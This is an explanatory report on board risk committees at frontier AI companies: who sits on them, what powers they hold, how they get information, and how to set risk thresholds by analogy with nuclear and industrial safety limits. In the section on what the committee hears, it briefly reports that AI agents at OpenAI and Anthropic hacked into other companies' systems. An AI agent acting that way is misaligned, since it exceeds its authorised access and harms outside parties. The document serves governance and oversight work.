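# Risk committees at AI companies: setting risk thresholds, checking assessment methods, and using subcommittees for cybersecurity and capabilities research

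## What a risk committee does in an AI company

A risk committee is a standing group that oversees how a company identifies, measures and limits the harm it could cause. Its members usually sit on the company's board of directors, which supervises the executives. Risk committees are familiar in banking, where regulators paid them growing attention after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, according to Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

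Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, face different dangers from those a bank faces. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list three kinds of catastrophic risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; advanced hacking; and AI systems that act harmfully on their own. They also point out that a model can do damage before its public release, because someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may behave in unintended ways while the company is using it internally. A committee that first reviews a model in the week of its launch is too late to prevent this earlier damage.

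Two international standards define "risk" differently. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, which includes lost revenue and even unexpected gains. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for safety work, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives priority to the safety definition, since the main aim with frontier AI is to protect human life. A director who learned risk management in another field may well use the ISO 31000 definition, and so focus on lawsuits against the company instead of harm to people.

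### Managing risk and overseeing it

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into five steps. In planning, the company decides what to assess and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyzes how likely and how bad each outcome would be, and evaluates the risk by comparing the result with the limit set in planning. The last step is mitigation, which reduces the risk until it is within that limit.

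Executives and their staff do nearly all of this work. Under guidance from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the governing body (here, the board) determines the organization's appetite for risk and oversees how management handles it, while management takes action to manage it. This division varies by company. Some boards are more hands-on than others, and in some countries the chief executive may chair the board. Still, there is a good reason to keep the two roles separate, because a director who chooses safeguards will later have to judge her own choice.

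Non-executive directors know less about the company than its executives do, because they work part-time and, as Schuett notes, depend heavily on what the executives tell them. Much of a risk committee's design is meant to compensate for this.

It also matters which sort of committee a company has, since quite different bodies go by similar names. When a company is considering whether to release a new model, a management committee of executives or senior staff makes or recommends the decision. Its members know the model well and understand how a delay would affect the company. A board committee asks them to justify the decision, and if their answers are poor, it can go to the full board, which has the power to replace the chief executive. An outside advisory body can give its opinion, but the company can ignore it unless a contract or a block of shares gives the body more power. In 2022 Axon,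 the maker of Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's members resigned, having few other options.

The name "risk committee" doesn't show whether a committee belongs to the board or to management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve AI companies, credited only the Emirati firm G42 with a formal risk committee and gave Meta and Amazon partial credit. But the review counts risk committees as part of a company's decision-making and scores board oversight separately, so G42's committee may be made up of managers.

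### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a company is finishing a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Its directors worry that a criminal group will use the model to attack an electricity grid and do more than $1 billion of damage. (The case and all its figures are invented.)

The directors decide to tolerate at most a 0.1 percent chance per year that the model makes such an attack possible. This is a **risk threshold**, a limit on risk itself, expressed as the likelihood and severity of a harm. The company must act if the risk exceeds that limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "risk tolerance" and recommends specifying a probability, a severity and a period of time.

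The staff can't measure that probability directly, so they choose an ability they can test. Here, they test whether the model can, without human help, find and exploit an unknown flaw in the kind of control software that grid operators run. That is a **capability threshold**, a level of ability at which the company must have stronger protection in place or halt. The test for it is called a capability evaluation. The protection consists of **safeguards**, which are measures that lower the likelihood or severity of a harm. In this case they include filters that block hacking requests, identity checks on customers, and security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

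The model crosses the capability threshold. The staff now estimate a 40 percent chance that a capable group will try to use it against a grid in a given year, and a 5 percent chance that such a group, with the model's full help, will succeed where it would otherwise have failed. Multiplying the two gives 2 percent a year, twenty times the risk threshold of 0.1 percent. If safeguards defeat nine attempts in ten, the remaining risk, called the **residual risk**, is 0.2 percent a year, still double the threshold. The company can build safeguards that defeat nineteen attempts in twenty, make the model worse at hacking, or keep it off the market.

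According to Campos and colleagues, a company's risk threshold and its model's capabilities determine how strong its safeguards must be, so the three cannot be discussed separately. If the company cannot make its safeguards that strong, they argue, it must pause development until it can. They add that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice the main thing a company can still adjust is the model's capabilities, which are what it sells.

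Suppose the staff bring the figure of 0.2 percent to the risk committee. It could be wrong because the assessment lacks **coverage**, the extent to which it considers all the serious ways harm could arise. For example, the staff may have considered only customers who abuse the public product, and forgotten the thief who copies the weights and runs the model without filters. The figure could also be wrong because the assessment lacks **soundness**, the extent to which its methods justify its conclusions. Perhaps "nine attempts in ten" comes from testers who spent one afternoon trying to get past the filters, when criminals would spend months. Improving one does not fix the other, so the company could test its filters for a year and still learn nothing about theft.

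### Three lines

Many industries use the three-lines model to catch such mistakes. It divides the work among the people who are responsible for a risk, the people who check and challenge them, and auditors who are independent of both. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries in which 75 percent said their organization followed the model, though the survey left out anyone who had not heard of it.

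In the grid example, the research lead in charge of the model and the executives above her are in the first line. They own the risk, run the capability evaluation, build the filters and produce the figure of 0.2 percent.

The company's risk team, led by a chief risk officer, is the second line of defense. It provides expertise the research lead lacks and challenges her with questions such as how long the testers had and whether anyone considered theft. In Schuett's design, the chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so the directors can hear about an objection even if the chief executive found it unpersuasive.

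Internal audit is the third line. The auditors check how the other two groups did their work, including whether the tests happened as the report describes, whether anybody answered the risk team's question about theft, and whether a manager could have released the model without approval. Gomez and colleagues sort such audits by what they examine. Model audits check whether the dangerous-capability tests reflect the model's real behavior. Audits of the surrounding systems cover things like access controls, monitoring and the protection of the weights, and governance audits cover release gates and the right to override them. Findings about the model become outdated fastest, because people keep discovering new ways past its safeguards. Findings about governance last longest and cost the least to produce, which will tempt some companies to audit only governance.

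The auditors report to the board, usually to its audit committee. A company with a separate risk committee must therefore make sure the findings reach both committees. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have already committed to some reporting of this kind. Gomez and colleagues read the code as requiring a signatory to assign responsibility for assessing its own risk processes and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but allowing it to choose who does the assessing.

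The model appeals to AI companies mainly because it exposes gaps in responsibility for risks. Schuett describes how two teams can each assume that the other is dealing with a risk. For example, the research lead might assume that the security team handles theft, while the security team assumes that her estimate already includes it. No one is then responsible for the risk, even though both are competent.

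Schuett also cites critics who point out that the risk team may see only what the people it checks choose to show it, that it often lacks the skill to challenge them, and that several layers of checking can lead everyone to assume that someone else is handling the problem. The IIA conceded in its guidance that people in second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. On July 8, 2026, it replaced that guidance with one of its *Statements of Position*, addressed mainly to boards. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, a commentary on the change, Marks complains that the new definition of the second line is so broad that half the company might fit it. His best example is information security, whose staff run their own controls and also advise and challenge others. A risk committee should therefore not rely only on the team that guards the model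 weights to judge how well they are guarded.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the arrangement reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. That is thin support for such a widespread structure, and it comes from companies that do not build frontier AI. Schuett thinks the way a company sets up the lines probably matters more than whether it has them. By late 2025 most AI companies had hardly begun to set them up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no central risk function at any of the twelve companies it reviewed and gave seven of them a score of zero for internal audit. Anthropic had a dedicated officer for its safety policy, but the review did not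 establish whether the post belonged with the people who make the decisions or with those who challenge them.

### The 2024 proposal

According to a 2024 research agenda on corporate governance at frontier AI labs, the risk committee should define appropriate risk thresholds, oversee the strengthening of safeguards, and ensure that risk assessment methods are sound and cover the full range of risks. The agenda also recommends that AI companies consider additional subcommittees, reporting to the risk committee, for cybersecurity and for advanced capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable.

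The agenda listed this committee with two others, one for audit and evaluations and one for ethics. It recommended that members of all three provide effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the knowledge, independence and standing to change a decision. It also recommended that they have real power, including the power to prevent a model's deployment and perhaps its training.

The agenda suggested the subcommittees in one sentence. It cited no company that had tried them, did not compare them with a single committee, and gave no reason for choosing these two subjects over, say, biological weapons. Subcommittees could be useful in the grid example, where the security team protects the weights and the research group determines how dangerous a stolen copy would be. But neither subcommittee might take responsibility for theft, just as neither team did.

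The research agenda leaves open which thresholds are appropriate and how far committee members should take part in risk management rather than oversee it. It is also inconsistent about who sets the thresholds. In one place the risk committee works to define them, and in another the company defines them "in consultation with" the committee.

Anyone who sets up such a committee has to settle these questions, and the order matters. A risk limit does not constrain the company unless the committee can enforce it. The company also has to define how much harm counts as "serious" before anyone can check whether an assessment covers every serious risk. Subcommittees come last because they are meant to fix specific problems, which the company should identify first.

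1. Who sits on the committee, what can they stop, and what do they learn that has not passed through the executives they oversee?
2. How much harm, at what probability, is too much, and who has the right to say so?
3. When AI companies have come up against limits they set for themselves, did the limits hold?
4. Does the assessment cover every serious route to harm, including theft and the company's own use of its models?
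5. Do its methods justify its conclusions?
6. What would a subcommittee on cybersecurity oversee that the full committee cannot?
7. What would one on advanced capabilities research oversee, and how early in the making of a model would it have to start?
8. Do separate committees improve oversight at all, or do they mostly add meetings?

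## Choosing the committee's members, powers and information

Six AI companies have promised that a board committee will oversee the safety of their models. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main clauses. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again. It will also designate an independent board committee to oversee the internal and external auditors and the people who run the controls, receive reports from all of them, and ensure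 that the company fixes any problems they find.

The clause on the committee leaves nearly everything else open, including what "independent" means, how many members the committee has, what they must know, how often they meet, and whether they can stop a release. A company could therefore comply by setting up an ineffective committee.

### What the Accord, Europe and the courts require

The Accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* points out. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Read the deal*, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER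 Act, with similar provisions on corporate governance and outside evaluation. On legislation, the Accord says only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and would aim to have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027. Executives could therefore choose the auditor a month before the committee first meets. At American listed companies, by contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the board's audit committee to appoint and oversee the financial auditor. At the January meeting, the committee will review only whether the company is complying with the Accord. The Accord sets no limit on risk, so a company could comply fully while its models were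 far more dangerous than its directors would accept.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. These are overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and providing assurance that the process works. A company can assign oversight to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. Signatories must also give those who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

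OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these duties, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but companies use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and they can be fined for breaking the Act.

The most important US law comes from the courts of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court held that directors have a duty to monitor their company. They can breach it by never making a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, or by setting one up and then ignoring its warnings.

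*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this duty to safety. In 2015, listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results, but board minutes showed no sign that the directors had heard about them. The company replied that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because neither fact meant that the *board* was monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

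A shareholder could make the same argument about an AI company whose directors never hear about dangerous capabilities. But the duty is easy to meet, since the plaintiff has to show bad faith. Directors who receive regular reports, discuss them and then make a terrible decision will usually have met it. The shareholder also sues on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and the people the model harmed get nothing. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the case does not bind the courts that would judge its directors.

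### A more exact rule from banking

The Federal Reserve's rules for large American banks are much more detailed. Under Regulation YY, a bank holding company with at least $100 billion in assets must have a board committee that deals only with risk. The committee must have a written charter, report directly to the full board, meet at least once a quarter, and keep full records of its proceedings, including its decisions about risk.

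At least one committee member must have experience managing the risks of large, complex financial firms. The chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the bank in the previous three years and is not a close relative of any of its recent executive officers. The bank also needs a chief risk officer, who reports to both the committee and the chief executive and sends the committee a report at least every quarter.

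AI companies could copy most of this with few changes. "Large, complex financial firms" would become something like "technologies that can kill many people". Quarterly meetings alone would be too rare, since a company may finish and release a model between two of them. They can be a minimum, with extra meetings before each major release or internal deployment.

Still, a bank can follow the rule and fail. Silicon Valley Bank was subject to it and had a risk committee when it collapsed in March 2023. But for about eight months of the previous year, the bank had no chief risk officer, the person who was supposed to keep the committee informed. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that management had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks.

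### Who should sit on the committee

The Accord and the Federal Reserve make the risk committee part of the board, and the EU code allows an alternative only if it is equally independent. The company still needs a management committee to prepare each decision.

Three to five members is a sensible size. A committee of two can deadlock, and if one member has a conflict of interest, the other decides alone. On a committee of ten, most members will leave the hard questions to the few who have read the papers.

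Choosing the members is harder. The 2024 research agenda compares possible overseers by how well they know the company and how independent they are of it. Those who know the company well often lack independence, because people usually get to know a company by working there. A head of research, for example, knows which safety tests her staff rushed, but she also reports to the chief executive, owns shares and may have promised the launch date herself. A retired central banker has no ties to the company but may not know what a good safety test looks like.

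Outside experts only partly solve this, because few people understand frontier models well, and many of those who do have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to get a research grant from one. A waiting period like the one for bank chairs makes members more independent, but their knowledge goes out of date faster in AI than in banking. Someone who left an AI company three years ago has never worked there on the models it sells now. It makes sense to apply the waiting period only to the chair, as the Federal Reserve does, and to allow another member who left an AI company recently, provided she has sold her shares.

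The committee needs at least one member who can see how a capability evaluation might be wrong. It also needs someone who has managed safety in an industry where mistakes can kill people, such as aviation, nuclear power or medicine. Experience in corporate finance, which boards often count as expertise in risk, won't help a director judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

A director may also depend on whoever can remove her. Stock exchanges pay little attention to this and judge independence mainly by a director's job and her financial ties to the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace a director who blocked a launch, even if she met the exchange's definition of independence. SpaceX's recent public offering likewise concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder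 LLC’*. A company with a controlling shareholder can reduce the problem by giving committee members fixed terms and promising to explain publicly why any of them leaves early.

### What the committee can stop

A committee may have the power only to advise, or it may be able to demand written answers, delay a release or block it. Its influence depends heavily on what happens when it does nothing.

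The committee will probably get much better information if the company needs its approval to release a model than if the company may release the model unless the committee objects. This holds even if the directors have the same legal power to say no in both cases. When approval is required, late papers delay the launch, so executives will make sure the papers arrive on time. If the release can go ahead without approval, an executive benefits from sending the papers late, because the directors then have no time to find a reason to object.

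Requiring approval makes directors partly responsible for a decision they are supposed to judge later, and a company that updates its models every few weeks can't convene the committee for every update. A reasonable compromise is to require approval only when a model crosses a capability threshold, and let management decide everything else and report afterward. The requirement should cover both the first internal deployment and the public release.

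Someone must also be able to overrule the committee, or two or three part-time directors could halt the company indefinitely. This should be the full board, voting on the record and giving its reasons in writing. If the chief executive can overrule the committee, it is only advisory.

A board may be unable to use even a strong legal power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, other investors and the company's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, put pressure on the directors. Altman returned five days later, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. Firing a chief executive is about the most drastic thing a board can do, and everyone with money in the company has a reason to resist it. Directors would find it far easier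 to defend a three-week delay of one model. A committee that can order such delays is less likely to have to choose between doing nothing and provoking a major conflict with the staff.

### What the committee hears, and how soon

According to Rugaber and colleagues, Zuckerberg said at the White House that the companies' boards would independently review the auditors' reports. That is useful but not enough, because auditors check what they are asked to check and may arrive months after the decision.

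Before a release, the committee needs the results of the capability evaluations, the staff's estimate of the residual risk, and an explanation of how they reached it. In the grid example, a director who sees only the figure of 0.2 percent a year cannot know that it depends on a single afternoon of testing. She should also see what the risk team objected to, how management answered, and what nobody tested. Disagreements are often the most useful part of the papers, but people tend to cut them first when writing a summary.

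Between releases, the committee should hear about security breaches, dangerous behavior by models, exceptions to the safety policy, and problems the company didn't fix by the date it promised. Papers for a planned decision should arrive at least a week in advance. News of a serious incident should reach the chair within a day, even if the staff don't yet understand what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times, and directors can't do anything about an ongoing attack if they only get a report two weeks later.

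Some of this information has to reach the committee without going through the executives it oversees. The chief risk officer and the head of internal audit should each meet the committee regularly without the chief executive present. The company should need the committee's approval to dismiss either of them, since an officer may not speak up if her boss can fire her for it. Other employees need a confidential way to reach the chair. Members should also be able to talk to the people who ran a test, not only the manager who presents the results.

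The committee also needs its own money. Audit committees of listed American companies can hire lawyers and other advisers without asking management, and the company has to pay. A risk committee should have the same right. Unlike an audit committee, it also needs access to the company's models. An expert adviser can do little with the filtered public version, so the company has to give her an unfiltered version and enough computing power to test it.

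A chair who also wants to ask her counterparts at rival companies what they require should see a lawyer first. The signatories of the Accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### The committees that exist

The table compares the main bodies. Those at Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are long-standing committees with broad duties. The three of these companies that signed the Accord could meet their promise by designating their existing committees or creating new ones.

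| Company | Body | Level | Members | Power over models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Board of the nonprofit parent | Zico Kolter (chair), Paul Christiano and others | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Management | Senior staff | Makes recommendations to executives |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Board | Vas Narasimhan, Chris Liddell | Not given in KSL's report |
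| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside the board | Neil Shah (chair), Ben Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, Christopher Stubbs and any others | None directly; elects most directors and gives advice |
| Google | Audit and Compliance Committee of its parent, Alphabet | Board | Independent directors | General oversight of risk |
| Meta | Audit & Risk Oversight Committee | Board | Independent directors | General oversight of risk |
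| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Board | Directors | Guidance on responsible AI |
| Nvidia | Audit Committee | Board | Independent directors | Oversight of financial and information-security risk |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Committee promised under the Accord | Board | Not named in CNA's report | Will review compliance with the Accord |

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia publish charters for their board committees, so anyone can check each committee's formal duties. But an audit committee already has to supervise the accounts, the financial auditors and legal compliance. It may discuss dangerous capabilities for only twenty minutes at the end of a long meeting, and accountants may be the only people present with relevant professional training.

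OpenAI's committee has changed the most. When the company created it in May 2024, its members were four directors, including Altman, and several heads of technical and safety teams. They knew the company well, but they were overseeing their own work. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into an independent committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments that kept the committee under the nonprofit parent and confirmed that it could halt a release. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board, and under those commitments he attends the for-profit company's board meetings only as an observer.

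Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, until he left in 2021. He therefore does fairly well on both of the research agenda's scales, though OpenAI was much smaller when he worked there.

The committee reportedly has the final say over releases, but how much control that gives it depends on the earlier steps. Under the safety framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation, executives decide, and the board can reverse their decision. This is the weaker arrangement described above, because the release goes ahead unless directors hear about a problem in time and step in.

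According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic's filing for a public stock offering disclosed a safety and risk committee with two members: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither man runs any part of Anthropic, and Narasimhan leads a company that has to prove its products are safe before selling them. But the committee has the problems of any two-person committee, and neither member has made a career in AI research, so they will depend heavily on staff or advisers to judge whether an evaluation is any good.

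Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the board. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. It cannot fire the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can replace directors who refuse to. The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The trustees named there and in KSL's report have backgrounds in global health, central banking, national security and physics.

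If the two committee members blocked a launch and the founders wanted to remove them, the trustees could in principle keep them on the board, provided the members hold seats that the trust fills. But Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He adds that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trust offers protection against outside investors but much less against the founders, whom a risk committee would most often have to refuse.

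Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. Nominating committees commonly recommend who joins a board and its other committees, so she may help choose the people who oversee her.

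### How to recognize a weak committee

A director can usually tell within a few meetings whether the committee works. Outsiders have less information, though shareholders of Delaware companies can demand certain internal records if they have a proper purpose. The shareholder in the Blue Bell case obtained board minutes this way, and they became his best evidence.

Late papers are the easiest sign to check. If 300 pages arrive the night before a vote, the directors cannot have read them, even if the minutes record that they did. A secretary can log when each set of papers arrived and how long before the launch date the committee met. If marketing had already announced the date when the committee met, the meeting was probably a formality.

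It also matters whether the committee has ever refused anything. In 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether OpenAI's committee had ever used its power to delay a release, because its proceedings are confidential. A record with no refusals is hard to interpret even for someone who can see it, because staff who know the directors will say no may fix a model before presenting it. So smaller effects matter too, such as extra tests, conditions attached to an approval, or a proposal that management withdrew. If a committee has changed nothing in two years, either the company is remarkably careful or the committee is not overseeing it.

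Public announcements often leave unclear who made a decision. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Rugaber and colleagues attribute the decision to the company, which could mean its executives, its directors or both. OpenAI could clarify this without revealing secrets. A company can publish each year how many models its committee reviewed, how many it approved without changes, how many it delayed, and how often the full board overruled it.

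The worst sign is directors learning about an incident from the press. After any serious incident, each member should record when they first heard of it and from whom. If a member first heard from the press, management either did not know what the company's systems were doing or did not tell the committee. If management knew but did not tell the committee, the committee can fix this with a reporting deadline and consequences for missing it. If management did not know, the company's monitoring has failed, and reporting rules will not help until the monitoring works.

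## How to define a risk threshold

A committee that can stop a release has to decide how much risk would lead it to do so, preferably before it sees the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they know how large it is. Executives who have spent a year and a lot of money on a model can find an argument for accepting almost any level of risk. If the directors have already set a risk threshold, executives who want to exceed it at least have to ask for an exception.

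Most limits that AI companies have published describe what a model can do without giving a probability. A typical one applies when a model offers "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that this phrase identifies the right concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. Two teams could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful.

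A company can get from a vague worry to a usable limit in six steps:

1. Choose the harm.
2. Choose how to measure it.
3. Set the limit.
4. Divide the limit among the things that could cause the harm.
5. Work out which model abilities would take the risk over the limit, and how strong the safeguards must then be.
6. Fix a warning level below that point, and decide what the company will do when a model reaches it.

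The directors should make the choices in the first four steps, because those are judgments about what the company may do to other people. The fifth step is mostly technical work for the staff.

### Choosing the harm and the measure

Deaths are the easiest serious harm to count, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies may want to begin with deaths and develop measures for harms such as social disruption later. The committee also has to choose a number of deaths. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The UK's National Risk Register uses a much higher number, calling an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people, according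 to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fifty deaths is a sensible starting point, since companies covered by the two laws have to look for harms of about that size anyway.

The simplest measure is the probability per year of an event that kills at least that many people. Anterola and colleagues instead use expected harm. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average damage from a success, then add up the results. This makes it easier to compare hacking with other dangers, but it treats one certain death a year as equal to a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths. Many people would consider the second much worse, and some regulators agree. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear rules, which allow an accident with 10 deaths a probability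 of 1 in 100,000 a year. For an accident with ten times as many deaths, the allowed probability is a hundred times lower.

A limit for "50 or more deaths" treats an attack that kills 50 people and a pandemic that kills 5 million as the same event. A committee worried about engineered diseases therefore needs at least one more limit, a far stricter one for much larger events.

The committee also has to decide which deaths count. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period might suit AI companies' business cycle, but someone who gets help from a model today may need several years to build a weapon, so a 12-month window would miss the attack. It is safer to express the limit per year but estimate the risk for several years ahead. The limit should cover deaths anywhere in the world, since the company sells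 its models nearly everywhere. To decide whether the model caused a harm, the company can use the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred without it. That test still includes many remote effects, so Koessler and colleagues suggest counting only direct ones. Such a rule would count the victims of an attack planned with the model but not workers who lose their jobs to it.

### Where other industries get their numbers

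There is no formula for how much risk is too much. Koessler and colleagues looked at aviation, nuclear power, shipping, spaceflight and the transport of hazardous materials, and found that most regulators had apparently copied a number from another industry or country. Some had looked at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. Few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. Shipping regulators tried to do this by estimating how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death it tolerates, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying that ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI, because a large part of the benefit may be scientific discoveries that add little to any company's revenue.

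The most useful precedent for a limit on the risk of 50 deaths comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to any single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site, a pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

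HSE based the number on a political judgment. It had studied the risk that industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, posed to people living nearby. After Parliament had discussed the reports and the installations had become safer, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI model has less in common with those installations than a dam or a stadium does, so a committee that adopts the number is following a precedent that has not been shown to suit AI.

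In HSE's scheme, a site that meets the limit must still make any tolerable risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means that the operator keeps reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI company should copy this requirement too. Otherwise its staff may treat 1 in 5,000 as a target and remove safeguards whenever the estimate is lower.

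HSE also says its criteria are guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reductions when the only concern is the risk of many deaths at once, rather than the risk to any one person. Safety consultants have complained about how companies use the numbers, for example in Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues' *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

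Nuclear regulators often set a limit on an event that comes before any deaths, such as core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to fail. Core damage may not release radiation outside the plant. Engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail much better than they can estimate deaths in a nearby town. NRC (1997), a paper by the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a "subsidiary objective" derived from the commission's goals for public health. The commission's advisory committee on reactor safety wanted to make the figure a fundamental goal, but the commissioners rejected this in 2000, according to a committee member who spoke at an NRC meeting.

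For an AI company, a capability threshold serves the same purpose as core damage does in nuclear safety. Staff can test for it, and it matters only because of the harm that may follow. If the link between the capability and the harm changes, the company should change the capability threshold, not the risk threshold.

These precedents vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A committee can find a respectable precedent for almost any limit in that range, so it should write down why it chose its precedent before anyone calculates which models would pass.

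### Dividing the limit

HSE's limit applies to each site, so it does not cap the total risk to the country. If Britain had 1,000 sites exactly at the limit, it could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths every five years. The same problem arises inside an AI company if it applies the full limit separately to each model, each kind of attack and each form of release.

American rules for rocket launches have used both separate and combined risk limits. Regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. In 2016 they replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. Koessler and colleagues report that the aim was to simplify licensing. A combined limit also lets operators divide the allowed risk among the hazards, so a rocket that produces no toxic gas can have slightly more risk from debris.

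Campos and colleagues describe a risk threshold as a budget that a company can divide among different risks. If the company wants to sell a very good coding model, it might assign more of the budget to cyberattacks and less to everything else. They recommend involving outside experts in the allocation and considering the benefits of each ability. The committee should approve the division, because a research lead who controls it can move some of the budget from a risk that nobody is working on to the one delaying her launch.

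The risk limit is hardest to divide among companies. A terrorist can use any company's model, and the public bears the risk from all of them. If four companies each allow themselves the whole limit, the public may face four times as much risk as intended. But no authority assigns shares, and a company that takes only a quarter cannot be sure its rivals will do the same.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

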